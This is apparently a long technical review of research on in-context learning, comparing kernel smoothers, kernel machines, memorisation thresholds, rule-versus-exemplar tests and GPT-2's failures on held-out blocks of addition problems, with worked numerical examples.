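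The 1-NN reference error is in some doubt because the supplement derives an error that depends on the square root of the variance, but its final formula omits the square root. With the stated variances, this formula gives an error between about 0.0016 and 0.0032, far below the 0.025 that would remain even with exact knowledge of the function. The models could not have beaten an error that low, so either the researchers' program used a different formula or the variances differed from those stated.

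The supplement gives no other values for the variances of the test functions. In a separate analysis, Akata and colleagues set the kernel's variance to 1. If the test functions also had a variance of 1, a constant answer would have an error of about 0.8, while a very close neighbour would still give an error of about 0.036, making 1-NN a much more serious competitor.

Another of their results makes the smaller value more plausible. They found no noticeable difference between errors on functions with one input and functions with up to four. In four dimensions, the nearest of 49 examples is typically about 7 or 8 units from the query. Under the smoothest kernel as printed, the function's values at those two points have a correlation of less than 0.05, so even the best method can do little better than predicting the mean. If the functions had a variance of 1, errors should have been many times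 larger in four dimensions than in one. The lack of a difference is easier to explain if the functions varied so little that a nearly constant answer was already quite accurate.

Akata and colleagues also report that, on functions with a short length scale, Qwen-3 sometimes had a lower error than Gaussian-process regression after a few examples. On average, no method can beat a Gaussian process with the correct kernel and noise level, so Qwen-3's advantage must be due to chance or to a poorly fitted Gaussian process. Comparisons on these functions are also not very informative when examples are few, because the best prediction is usually close to the mean.

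### Inferring a kernel from a model's answers

Akata and colleagues also tried to identify the kernel that best describes Qwen-3's predictions. For each prompt, they calculated the distribution of answers that a Gaussian process predicts under each of several kernels, and measured how likely the model's answer was under each distribution. For functions with one input, the answers were most likely under Matérn ½, the roughest kernel. They initially interpreted this as a bias towards rough functions, in contrast to people, who seem to favour smooth ones.

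They caution, however, that this test favours rough kernels because their distributions are wider. Suppose two kernels predict the same mean, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.10. An answer that is 0.1 away from the mean has a probability density of about 0.05 under the narrow distribution and 2.4 under the wide one. The rough kernel will therefore appear to fit a model with noisy predictions better, whatever method the model uses.

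To check the test, they replaced the language models with Gaussian processes whose kernels they knew. Predictions from a process with the smooth kernel still scored higher under the rough one, so the test could not identify the kernel that produced them. Width alone cannot explain this failure, because an answer exactly at the mean has a higher density under the narrow distribution (13.3) than under the wide one (4.0). A process should therefore score its own mean predictions highest, unless the predicting and scoring processes have different settings.

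When the researchers allowed for extra noise in the models' answers, smoother kernels scored higher in some cases, but the preference for short length scales remained. With three or four inputs, the smoothest kernel scored highest even without this correction. These results do not support a firm conclusion about which kernel, if any, describes the models.

Fine-tuning the smallest Qwen-3 model on smooth functions brought its error on new functions closer to that of Gaussian-process regression. The model might have learned a more suitable similarity measure, or just to keep its answers within the usual range of labels. A Llama model given the same training had higher likelihoods, which Akata and colleagues attribute mainly to less noise in its predictions.

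### Choosing baselines

The constant mean, which predicts the average of the labels in the prompt for every input, is the simplest baseline and should be in every comparison. A model that cannot beat it has not been shown to use the relation between inputs and labels.

The nearest-neighbour baseline should have a tuned k, because averaging several labels reduces noise. A kernel smoother needs a tuned bandwidth for the same reason. With several input variables, it also needs a separate scale for each, so that irrelevant variables don't affect its predictions.

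The comparison should include ridge regression and kernel ridge regression, both with tuned penalties, to test whether a model that beats the smoothers is doing anything beyond fitting coefficients to the examples. If the model's individual predictions match those of kernel ridge regression, including the errors, that supports the kernel-machine account and counts against the smoothing account.

For a transformer trained on regression tasks, researchers should tune the baselines on other functions from the same distribution, because the transformer has had millions of functions from which to learn how much to smooth. Von Oswald and colleagues did something similar for gradient descent, choosing its learning rate on 10,000 tasks. For a pretrained language model, tuning the baselines on the prompt alone is fairer, by hiding each example in turn and predicting it from the others.

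Finally, some queries should have correct answers outside the range of the labels. Akata and colleagues drew queries and examples from the same interval, and their functions had no overall trend, so staying within the range of the labels would seldom have added much to a smoother's error. A steep linear function with a query beyond the last example would be a better test. The coefficients should be unusual, as in y = 3.71x − 1.26, because a language model that continues 2, 4, 6 correctly may just be reproducing a common sequence from its training text.

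## A kernel machine that learns in context

The transformers in Garg and colleagues' main experiment saw so many functions in training that a general regression method was the best thing they could learn. A model whose training prompts keep repeating a small set of tasks can instead recognise the task and recall its answer. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) designed a regression problem in which these two methods give different answers. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) trained a kernel machine with fixed features on the same problem. The machine came close to the general method first and recalled tasks from training later.

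### The memorising and generalising solutions

Raventós and colleagues drew a pool of T tasks, each a list of eight coefficients from a standard normal distribution. For every training prompt, they picked one task from the pool, drew 16 new inputs and computed the labels, adding noise with a variance of 0.25. A transformer learned to predict each label from the input-label pairs before it. They then tested it on new prompts, using tasks from both inside and outside the pool.

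The memorising solution has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks. It checks how well each stored task β_t fits the pairs in the prompt, then averages the stored tasks:

β̂ = Σ w_t β_t / Σ w_t, where w_t = exp(−Σ(yᵢ − β_t·xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance. The formula is a kernel smoother that stores tasks instead of demonstrations. Its Gaussian kernel compares the labels in the prompt with the labels that each stored task would give, and σ² sets the kernel's bandwidth.

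The generalising solution is ridge regression on the prompt with a penalty of σ². It has the lowest average error on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

Suppose the pool contains only y = x and y = −x, the noise variance is 1, and a prompt comes from the new task y = 2x. The correct answer to the query x = 5 is 10.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Memorising solution | Generalising solution |
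|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4.82 | 5.00 |
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 5.00 | 8.33 |
| (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) | 5.00 | 9.33 |

After one demonstration, the memorising solution gives y = x a weight of 0.607 and y = −x a weight of 0.011, so its estimated slope is 0.96. More demonstrations only concentrate its weight on the nearest stored task, and its slope cannot exceed 1. But if the prompt comes from the stored task y = x, with demonstrations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the memorising solution gives the correct answer of 5.00, while ridge regression gives 4.67. Training favours the memorising solution because every training prompt comes from the pool.

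### How many tasks a transformer needs

With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer's error stayed close to that of the memorising solution. With more tasks, the transformer moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising solution. It also did better than a blurred version of that solution, in which each stored task becomes a Gaussian cloud of the best possible width. An imprecise memory of the pool therefore does not explain the transformer's performance on new tasks.

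Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training prompts per task moved the transformer towards memorising, while above it they moved the transformer towards ridge regression, even though the memorising solution still had a lower training error. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. The memorising solution would need the number of tasks to grow much faster, because the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

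Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformers above the threshold had simply not trained for long enough to memorise. They trained a smaller transformer, with a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, for up to two million steps. With small pools, it approached ridge regression and then moved away. This turning point came later for larger pools, roughly in proportion to T^0.47. With more than 2¹⁰ tasks, no turning point appeared, although one should have appeared within the run if the trend had held. They concluded that underfitting alone could not explain the change.

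### How fixed features can perform regression

Turnbull and Simon used kernel ridge regression in place of the transformer. Each stored example is a whole training prompt, written as one list of numbers, paired with the answer to its query. A prompt with L demonstrations and d coefficients has (d + 1)L + d numbers, or 47 when d = 5 and L = 7. Their theory covers rotation-invariant kernels, which compare two prompts using only the dot product of their lists and the lists' lengths as vectors.

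A simple kernel of this type, (z·z′)³, shows how such a machine can solve a task it has never seen. Its features are all the products of three numbers from the prompt. If the prompt contains one demonstration (x₁, y₁) and a query x, one feature is y₁x₁x. For the demonstration −1 → −2 and the query 5, this feature is (−2)(−1)(5) = 10, the correct answer for doubling. It gives the correct answer for any task y = wx, provided x₁ is 1 or −1. The feature exists before training, so training only has to give it the right weight.

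For other inputs, the product has the wrong size. The demonstration 2 → 4, for example, gives 40 instead of 10. Longer prompts reduce this problem, because the sum Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x) over many random demonstrations is close to a fixed multiple of the correct answer, and one weight can correct for that multiple. Apart from the learning rate, the sum is also the prediction after one step of gradient descent from zero. Turnbull and Simon calculate that this part of the kernel machine's answer recovers on average L/(L + d + 1) of a new task's coefficients. With d = 5, that is 54 per cent when L = 7 and 94 per cent when L = 100.

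### Learning one degree at a time

A kernel machine needs fewer examples to learn components of a function with large eigenvalues, as in the theory of the neural tangent kernel. For the kernels in this study, the components are approximately polynomials, and the lower-degree ones have larger eigenvalues. Because all the training prompts come from the pool, the function to be learned is the memorising solution. The kernel machine therefore learns the memorising solution in order of degree:

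- The degree-one part applies the average of the stored tasks to the query.
- The degree-three part is mainly the sum Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which approximates ridge regression.
- The higher-degree parts depend on finer details of the pool and pull the answer towards stored tasks.

The pool of y = x and y = −x shows where the higher-degree parts come from. If S = Σ xᵢyᵢ and the noise variance is 1, the memorising solution's slope is exactly tanh(S), which for small S expands to S − S³/3 + … S has degree two, so after multiplication by the query the first term has degree three and the second has degree seven. The first term keeps growing with the slope of the new task, while the full function levels off at 1 or −1. Turnbull and Simon warn that truncating a series like this gives the wrong coefficients for the kernel machine, so the example only illustrates the order of the terms.

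Ridge regression lacks the terms that favour particular stored tasks because a normal distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance. Describing a finite pool of tasks also requires skewness, kurtosis and higher-order statistics. For example, the slopes 1 and −1 have the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution, but their average fourth power is 1 instead of 3. Turnbull and Simon prove that replacing the pool with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance turns the memorising solution into ridge regression.

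### Experiments with fixed features

In the main experiment, d = 5, L = 7 and T = 16. Turnbull and Simon trained kernel machines on up to 5 × 10⁴ prompts, and the measured errors closely matched the theory. The experiment did not reach the memorising phase, which the theory predicts at much larger numbers of prompts. The published curves extend to 10¹² prompts, 20 million times as many as in the experiment. A direct check at that size would need a table of 10²⁴ kernel scores.

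The memorisation experiment used a two-layer network with random, frozen first-layer weights, which approximates a kernel machine and can train on far more prompts. With d = 4, L = 5 and eight tasks, the network's error on new tasks fell below that of the memorising solution after about 10⁵ to 10⁶ prompts and began to rise after about 10⁷. The network therefore learned to solve new tasks and then partly lost that ability, even though its features were fixed.

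Another network of this kind, with d = 3 and L = 96, was trained on only four tasks. The tasks had a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, as the vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) do. The network solved new tasks almost perfectly and had not memorised the four after about 800 million prompts. This was a single run, but it shows that a pool of tasks with the right mean and covariance does not always need to be large.

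The features were fixed, but the researchers chose them with the task in mind, which made these experiments easier. For the main experiment and the frozen networks, they designed a kernel that multiplies a similarity score for the demonstrations by the dot product of the two queries. This kernel is not rotation-invariant, and it builds in the assumption that answers are linear in the query. In the main experiment, they also rescaled the inputs in each prompt so that they were equally spread in every direction, which makes the ridge regression prediction exactly a constant multiple of Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). In a separate test, an ordinary Gaussian kernel also followed the predicted curves, but only up to about 25,600 prompts.

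They also trained frozen networks on pools of 1 to 1,024 tasks and reproduced the general pattern that training on more tasks improves performance on new ones. They stopped each run once its error on new tasks approached the lowest the degree-three solution could achieve. The experiment therefore shows that fixed features can produce this pattern before memorisation begins, but not whether Raventós and colleagues' threshold persists with longer training.

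### Delaying memorisation in transformers

Transformers do learn features, so Turnbull and Simon tested whether the same statistics matter for them. They trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks with d = 8 and L = 16. All the pools had the same mean and covariance. One pool was otherwise an ordinary random sample. The other two included the negative of each task, which removes skewness. Turnbull and Simon also adjusted the tasks in these two pools so that one had reduced kurtosis and the other had almost none.

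All the transformers first approached ridge regression. Those trained on the ordinary pool began to memorise earliest, and those trained with reduced kurtosis began later. Those trained with almost no kurtosis continued to generalise until the end of training. The number of tasks was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the difference. Comparing the two symmetric pools isolates the effect of kurtosis better, because the ordinary pool is also skewed.

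These results support the theory's prediction about what delays memorisation, but they do not show that a transformer computes its answers the way a kernel machine would. Each run also used only about 19 million prompts, compared with 128 million in Raventós and colleagues' standard runs. The theory predicts that the transformers would eventually memorise the last pool by using still higher-order statistics.

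### The competing-circuits explanation

Other researchers explain the loss of in-context learning as one circuit replacing another. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reported that in-context learning appeared and then gave way to answers stored in the weights, while training loss kept falling. This happened even when every prompt contained the information needed to answer. In a simplified version of the task, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that in-context learning gave way to a hybrid strategy, in which the network took the possible labels from the prompt but used its weights to match them to inputs. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

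Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) give the most detailed evidence for separate circuits in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a pool of K Markov chains with ten states each. One circuit is an induction head, which relies on matches within the sequence and so also works for chains outside the pool. The other averages information about all the neighbouring pairs in the sequence into one vector that identifies the chain, and a feed-forward network then retrieves that chain's probabilities. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from another sequence, the transformer's predictions followed the other sequence's chain.

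With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised without ever forming an induction head, while with more chains the induction head formed first. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between the circuits. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity raised it tenfold. Near the threshold, networks with different random starting weights either formed the induction head early or did not form it during the experiment.

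Turnbull and Simon's kernel theory does not predict this split, because kernel ridge regression has no random starting weights and gives a single answer for a given training set. But their frozen networks show that the rise and fall of in-context learning is not by itself evidence of competing circuits. Both explanations could also be right about transformers, because the kernel theory describes the order in which a model learns parts of a function, and a transformer could learn those parts in separate circuits.

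The explanations differ more clearly about what happens after very long training. A kernel machine that can store unlimited prompts will eventually memorise any finite pool, so Turnbull and Simon treat generalisation as a form of underfitting. Gibson and colleagues propose a second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, above which their transformer lacks the capacity to memorise and generalises indefinitely. They inferred this threshold from the delay between the appearance of the induction head and memorisation, which grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, the delay for 6,300 chains would be 25 times that for 3,500. Extrapolating separately from the fraction of chains memorised gives a threshold of about 5,000. A capacity limit would also explain why Raventós and colleagues' small transformer needed more tasks to generalise when they made it wider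 or deeper.

### From linear tasks to language

Turnbull and Simon's theory covers linear tasks with normally distributed inputs and prompts of a fixed length. They tested its approximate eigenvalues numerically for several kernels but have not proved the approximation in general. The theory also underestimates some errors when d = 1. Another obstacle is the number of prompts required. They estimate that the degree-three part takes about L²d²/2 prompts to learn, or roughly 600 in the main experiment. But in a test with d = 4 and L = 4, where the formula gives 128 prompts, a model with random fixed features needed about 4,000 just to do better than the memorising solution on new tasks. They acknowledge that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient.

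It is also unclear how to apply the theory to natural language. The theory needs the statistics of the tasks to predict when memorisation begins, but Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a text collection into tasks or measure their diversity. The loss of in-context learning is not inevitable, either. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) found that it persisted in a synthetic task and only partly faded in a task with handwritten characters, even after millions of training steps. The paper predicts a loss when answers stored in the weights end up more accurate than those learned from the prompt. Ordinary text encourages both kinds of learning, because the beginning of a document has no useful context before it, while later passages often do.

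## The missing-combination test for rules and resemblance

In regression, an answer outside the range of the stored labels rules out a smoother, but category labels have no such range. Psychologists faced this problem when they asked whether people sort objects by rules or by resemblance. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) adapted the psychologists' experiments for neural networks in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. In their test, a learner sees three of the four combinations of two features and must label the fourth.

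### Exemplar models of categorisation

According to exemplar theories, people remember individual members of a category and classify a new object by its similarity to them. Roger Shepard and Jih-Jie Chang studied this kind of generalisation in 1963, and Robert Nosofsky developed it into the generalised context model in the 1980s. In the version that *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* uses, the distance between a new object i and a stored object j is

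dᵢⱼ = c Σ wₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|

Here xᵢₖ is 1 if object i has feature k and 0 otherwise. The weights wₖ sum to one and represent how much attention a person pays to each feature. The number c sets how quickly similarity, e^(−dᵢⱼ), falls with distance. The probability of choosing a category is the total similarity to its stored members divided by the total similarity to all stored objects. The model is therefore a kernel smoother over category labels, and a larger c means a narrower bandwidth. John Kruschke's ALCOVE model (1992) also learns a weight for each stored example, which brings it closer to a kernel machine.

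Rule-based theories hold that people use as few features as they need to separate the categories. Later hybrid models combine rules with similarity. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* reports experiments in which participants received a perfectly predictive rule and some examples of it. Similarity to the examples still affected their judgements, even when it caused errors, so human judgements are not a benchmark for pure rule use.

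### Three combinations and a missing fourth

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) includes a version of the test for language models. In one prompt, a red triangle and a red square are labelled "hib" and a blue square is labelled "fep", and the model must label a blue triangle. In the paper's notation, the three known combinations are AX, AW and BW, and the missing one is BX. Colour alone predicts the label, so a rule learner answers "fep".

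Suppose that each mismatched feature multiplies the similarity by 0.1. The table gives the scores for a smoother that weights colour and shape equally.

| Stored example | Label | Shared with the blue triangle | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle (AX) | hib | Shape | 0.10 |
| Red square (AW) | hib | Nothing | 0.01 |
| Blue square (BW) | fep | Colour | 0.10 |

The smoother gives "fep" a probability of 0.10/0.21, or 48 per cent, close to an even split. The red square hardly affects this probability because it has nothing in common with the blue triangle. The red square is decisive for a rule learner, because the two red objects have the same label despite their different shapes.

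A model might also answer "fep" because it gives colour more weight than shape, whatever the examples are. The control condition measures this preference by leaving out the red square, so colour and shape predict the labels equally well. If a colour mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.05 and a shape mismatch by 0.2, a smoother answers "fep" 80 per cent of the time in the control and 77 per cent in the full test. Someone who saw only the full-test result might mistake the smoother for a rule learner.

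The small fall from 80 to 77 per cent occurs because the added example is labelled "hib". With a fixed kernel, such an example can only increase the total weight on "hib", so it can never make the smoother more likely to answer "fep". If adding the red square does make a model more likely to answer "fep", no fixed smoother over the examples can explain the change.

Kernel machines can behave differently from smoothers. Let "fep" be +1 and "hib" −1, and let s be the similarity between items that differ in one feature, so that items that differ in two have similarity s². To predict the label of the blue triangle, kernel ridge regression with a negligible penalty weights the labels of the red triangle and the blue square by s each, and the label of the red square by −s². The prediction is −s + s² + s = s². With a narrow kernel (s = 0.1) this is 0.01, almost a tie. With a wide kernel (s = 0.9)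 it is 0.81, clearly "fep", while a smoother with the same kernel gives "fep" only 34 per cent of the weight.

Dasgupta and colleagues modelled an exemplar learner with Gaussian processes and found a similar effect of bandwidth. The Gaussian process became more rule-like as the kernel widened. Passing the test is therefore evidence against smoothing but not against every kernel machine.

### Networks trained from scratch

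Dasgupta and colleagues replaced the control with a condition that leaves out the red triangle, so the learner has never seen a triangle of any colour. In this condition, the smoother in the table would answer "fep" 91 per cent of the time, because the blue square is the only similar example. A rule learner answers correctly in both this condition and the full test. They measure how far a learner relies on exemplars by how much its accuracy drops when the red triangle is put back.

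One of their experiments used a small recurrent network trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". The network classified 84 per cent of the test reviews correctly when the word appeared in none of the training reviews. Accuracy fell to 30.1 per cent when the word appeared in about half of the training reviews with the opposite sentiment, because the network treated it as a sign of sentiment.

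That fall partly reflects how easy the word was to learn. In the control condition, where the word and the sentiment predicted the label equally well, accuracy was only 19.7 per cent. The extra examples raised accuracy about 10 points above the control, which is a move towards the rule. The network therefore looks strongly exemplar-based if judged by the fall, but slightly rule-based if judged against the control.

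Networks that classified photographs of faces also relied on exemplars. On average, they did so even when the two features were equally easy to learn. Removing all the blond women from one network's training data, which would not be expected to help a rule learner, raised its accuracy at identifying blond men as male from 60.2 to 75.1 per cent.

Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on artificial objects, each a list of 64 numbers. The first 32 numbers encoded one feature and the last 32 encoded the other, which ensured that neither was easier to learn. In one experiment the labels stayed the same throughout training, so the transformer had to store them in its weights. When tested on the missing combination, it followed the rule every time in all ten training runs.

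In another experiment, the labels changed with every prompt, so the transformer had to read them from the examples. It learned to do this on prompts that showed three kinds of object four times each and ended with a query of one of those kinds. When the query was the missing combination, the transformer chose the two candidate labels equally often. The researchers had included a third label to detect random guessing, and the transformer rarely chose it, so the even split came from resemblance.

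The even split does not fit the smoother's formula exactly. Chan and colleagues showed BW twice as often as the other combinations to balance the labels. A smoother counts every copy, so with the similarities in the table it would give B's label 0.20/0.31, or 65 per cent. Chan and colleagues report the same pattern of results with and without the extra copies, which suggests that the transformer compared kinds of object without counting how many times each appeared.

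They argue that the training prompts favoured neither strategy, because either applying a rule or comparing with exemplars would solve them. However, every training query had examples of its own kind in the prompt, so the transformer could answer by finding the closest match, and training did not reward it for learning that a feature was irrelevant. When they trained a transformer on prompts that required the rule, it applied the rule to new prompts every time. The preference for exemplars therefore depends on the training data and is not a fixed property of attention.

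The recurrent network and the face classifiers also stored what they learned in their weights, but they relied heavily on exemplars, so networks do not always follow rules when the information is in their weights. The two studies differ in both architecture and data, so they do not show which of these caused the different results.

### Pretrained language models in 2022

Chan and colleagues gave the version with coloured shapes to a language model with 70 billion weights, trained on text from the web. Each prompt repeated its examples six times in random order. They averaged the results over four phrasings, such as "red circle" and "a circle that is red", which all gave similar patterns.

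In the control condition, the model generalised by colour more often than by shape. Adding a red square labelled "hib" made colour the predictive feature, and the model generalised by colour even more often. Labelling the red square "fep" instead made shape the predictive feature, and the model generalised by shape more often than in the control. Its behaviour was only partly rule-based, because it did not always follow the predictive feature.

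A tendency to choose the most common label cannot explain these shifts, because in both versions the added object makes one label twice as common as the other, and the rule requires the less common one. But the model sometimes answered with a word that was neither label. If it did so less often with the longer prompts, that could account for part of the increase.

The language model with seven billion weights was less rule-based than the largest one, and the version with one billion weights was almost purely exemplar-based. Increasing the size of the transformers trained on artificial objects had no such effect, but even the largest of these was far smaller than the language models. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language favours rule-based generalization because it combines a limited set of words in many ways, but that only large models learn this structure from text.

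These results are from 2022, and even the largest model tested is far less capable than 2026 models. If the trend with size continued, current models should be more rule-based on this task, but the experiment cannot show that they are. It also tested only learning from the prompt, because testing what a model has stored in its weights would have required control over its training text.

### A kernel that favours the relevant feature

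A defender of the resemblance account can reply that a smoother passes the test if its kernel gives enough weight to colour. In the generalised context model, the similarities in the table correspond to c = 4.6 and equal attention weights. Putting 90 per cent of the attention on colour raises the similarity of the blue square to 0.63 and lowers that of the red triangle to 0.016. The probability of "fep" then rises from 48 to 96 per cent, even though the model still only compares the query with stored examples.

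Psychologists have used this flexibility to defend exemplar models against apparent evidence for rules. In Nosofsky's model, people learn to attend to the features that matter for the task. Attention stretches the space of objects along those features and shrinks it along the others, which can produce behaviour that looks like rule-following.

In the control condition, with the same 90 per cent of attention on colour, the smoother would output "fep" 98 per cent of the time without the red square and 96 per cent with it, so adding the square would still not make "fep" more likely. To reproduce the language model's behaviour, the kernel would have to change with the prompt, giving more weight to colour when the red square is "hib" and to shape when it is "fep".

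A transformer could do this, because its later layers compare representations that earlier layers have adjusted to the other examples. But the adjustment must use the fact that two objects of different shapes share a label, and a rule learner uses the same fact to discover that shape is irrelevant. The wider dispute about learned feature spaces includes whether the result still counts as resemblance.

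### Rule induction in later models

Some rules are harder to imitate by reweighting features. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used an experiment in which people learn the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". Participants see sets of one to five objects that vary in size, colour and shape. They decide which objects are wudsy and then learn the correct answers. The rule may be simple ("blue"), combine features ("blue or small, but not both") or depend on the rest of the set ("the only medium-sized object").

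With a rule of the last kind, the same object can be wudsy in one set and not in another, so no weighting of its own size, colour and shape can give the right answer in both. A smoother would need to compare whole sets or use features that already encode the relation.

Loo and colleagues say that similarity-based models had described human learning on this task far less well than Bayesian models that start with logical operators such as "and" and "not" and search for combinations that fit the examples. They turned the objects into text and found, across four experiments, that language models fitted human behaviour at least as well as the Bayesian models. The two kinds of model made different predictions about which rules people infer, so the language models were probably not just carrying out the same Bayesian procedure.

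This counts against a simple smoother over individual objects, but it does not establish that the models use explicit rules. A system can match people's answers and errors by another method, and Loo and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models use operations that only resemble logical ones. The researchers also explored fine-tuning, which goes beyond learning from a prompt.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rules they used to solve puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a transformation, and the solver applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3, which received the grids as numbers and could run Python code, solved 75.6 per cent of the puzzles. People, who saw the grids as images, solved 73 per cent.

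About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 per cent for people. A few of these rules were little more than lookup tables with one entry for each demonstration, which can give the right answer to a new grid only by coincidence. In one puzzle, a grey template determines the shape of the answer, but o3 ignored it and linked each final shape to the number of coloured cells in its demonstration.

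Most of the other unintended rules that Beger and colleagues describe are still rules rather than comparisons with stored examples. Some use the arbitrary numbers that encode the colours, for example by extending the colour with the higher number. In the missing-combination test, this counts as choosing the wrong feature. The 27 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often o3 relied on exemplars, and the paper gives no separate count for the case-by-case rules.

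A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer. In this setting, o3's rules matched its grids 98.1 per cent of the time, so they are informative about its answers but do not show how it computed them. When Beger and colleagues ran each of three models three times on 48 puzzles, without Python, the models gave the same type of rule every time on only 54 to 56 per cent of the puzzles that could be compared. They did not test models newer than o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

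## Addition with a block of examples removed

The missing-combination test withholds one pairing of two features. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) withheld a whole block of neighbouring sums from a language model's training data, then tested the model on those sums.

Hu and colleagues define two kinds of reasoning by how a model behaves when training examples are removed. In case-based reasoning, removing certain examples, such as those closest to a test question, makes the model fail. In rule-based reasoning, the choice of examples hardly matters, as long as they contain what the model needs to learn the rule. They do not suggest that a case-based model searches a database.

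Following a rule also takes some memory. To add 42 and 57 column by column, a person has to know that 2 + 7 = 9 and 4 + 5 = 9. Hu and colleagues call such facts unit rules. They count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of unit rules, small enough for a reasonably sized training set to cover.

### A hole in the middle of the square

They fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, separately on five tasks:

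- adding two numbers from 0 to 99
- adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113
- adding in base 9
- calculating a + 2b + 3 from two numbers a and b
- working out how many chickens and rabbits live on a farm from the number of heads and legs

GPT-2 trained on a random 70 per cent of the examples answered all the others correctly. For the main test on addition, Hu and colleagues removed the 441 sums, out of 10,000, in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60. This left far more sums for training than the random split did. GPT-2 still answered correctly near the edges of the removed square but failed in the middle, which left a hole in the map of its accuracy. Holes also appeared in the other tasks, in squares at other positions, and with GPT-2-medium, which has 355 million weights.

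Unfamiliar tokens cannot explain the hole, because every token in the removed sums also occurred elsewhere in the training data. The numbers from 40 to 60 did become rarer, but the hole remained when the researchers repeated examples to even out the frequencies.

When Hu and colleagues removed only the sums with both numbers between 45 and 55, a square with a side of 10, GPT-2 answered all of them correctly. Its accuracy fell as the side grew to 20, 30 and 40. GPT-2-medium did worse than GPT-2 on the smallest square but generally better on the larger ones.

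The hole persisted with more data and numbers up to 500. But the researchers also enlarged the square in proportion, so its middle was about 50 away from the nearest training example instead of about 10. The experiment therefore does not show whether more data would help with a square of fixed size.

### What different methods would answer to 50 + 50

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surrounding examples, but a numerical smoother with a narrow bandwidth would not reproduce GPT-2's pattern of errors. GPT-2 failed in the middle of the removed square and succeeded near its edges, whereas the smoother would succeed in the exact middle and fail towards two of the corners. For 50 + 50, the four closest remaining pairs are 39 + 50, 50 + 39, 61 + 50 and 50 + 61, whose answers of 89, 89, 111 and 111 average to the correct 100. For 45 + 45, the two closest pairs both give 84, so their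 average misses the correct answer of 90.

The hole in the a + 2b + 3 task counts against numerical smoothing in the same way, since the four pairs closest to (50, 50) average 153, the correct answer. The hole in the remainder task, however, is compatible with numerical smoothing. The removed square is centred on 56 + 56, where the correct answer is 112, but the closest pairs give 101 and 10 (because 123 leaves a remainder of 10), which average 55.5.

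A language model chooses among tokens, so it does not have to average nearby answers. A vote among the closest examples to 50 + 50 gives 89 or 111, never 100, which is consistent with GPT-2's failure on the larger square. But the same vote fails on the smaller square, where the closest pairs give 94 and 106 and GPT-2 was right. Even if 50 + 50 were the only missing sum, its closest neighbours would give 99 and 101. Voting can therefore explain GPT-2's successes only if the model measures similarity in a learned feature space where pairs with the same sum lie close together.

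Another possibility is that the model learned an incomplete rule. Column addition has 200 possible steps, one for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1. Removing all pairs between 40 and 60 removes every example in which both tens digits are 4 or 5. If a model learns each column separately, 400 of the 441 missing sums require a step it has never seen. If it can reuse steps from the units column, it still hasn't seen 4 + 4 + 1, 4 + 5 + 1, 5 + 4 + 1 or 5 + 5 + 1, and 180 of the missing sums require one of these. Removing the smaller square leaves every step in the training data.

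| Method | 50 + 50, with 40–60 removed | 50 + 50, with 45–55 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four closest answers | 100 | 100 |
| Vote among the four closest answers | 89 or 111 | 94 or 106 |
| Column steps, learned separately for each column | Missing step | 100 |
| Column steps, shared between columns | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2, middle of the square | Mostly wrong | 100 |

Separate steps for each column fit both results in the middle of the square, but they do not explain GPT-2's success near the edges. The sum 40 + 40 is right next to the training examples, but it also needs a tens step that is missing from them. Closeness therefore seems to matter as well. A person who knows 4 + 4 and what a carry does could work out 4 + 4 + 1, so even if the data do not fully determine the rule, the results in the hole show that GPT-2 did not make that inference.

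The perfect scores on random splits are weak evidence that a model has learned rules. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, built a lookup table from the column steps in the training data for two-digit addition. The table got every held-out sum right in a random 80/20 split, but got every one wrong when the split removed particular combinations of tens digits and carries from training. For modular addition, *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that kernel methods need a constant fraction of all possible pairs to learn the task. A large random split may supply that many, so a perfect score on one does not rule out a kernel machine.

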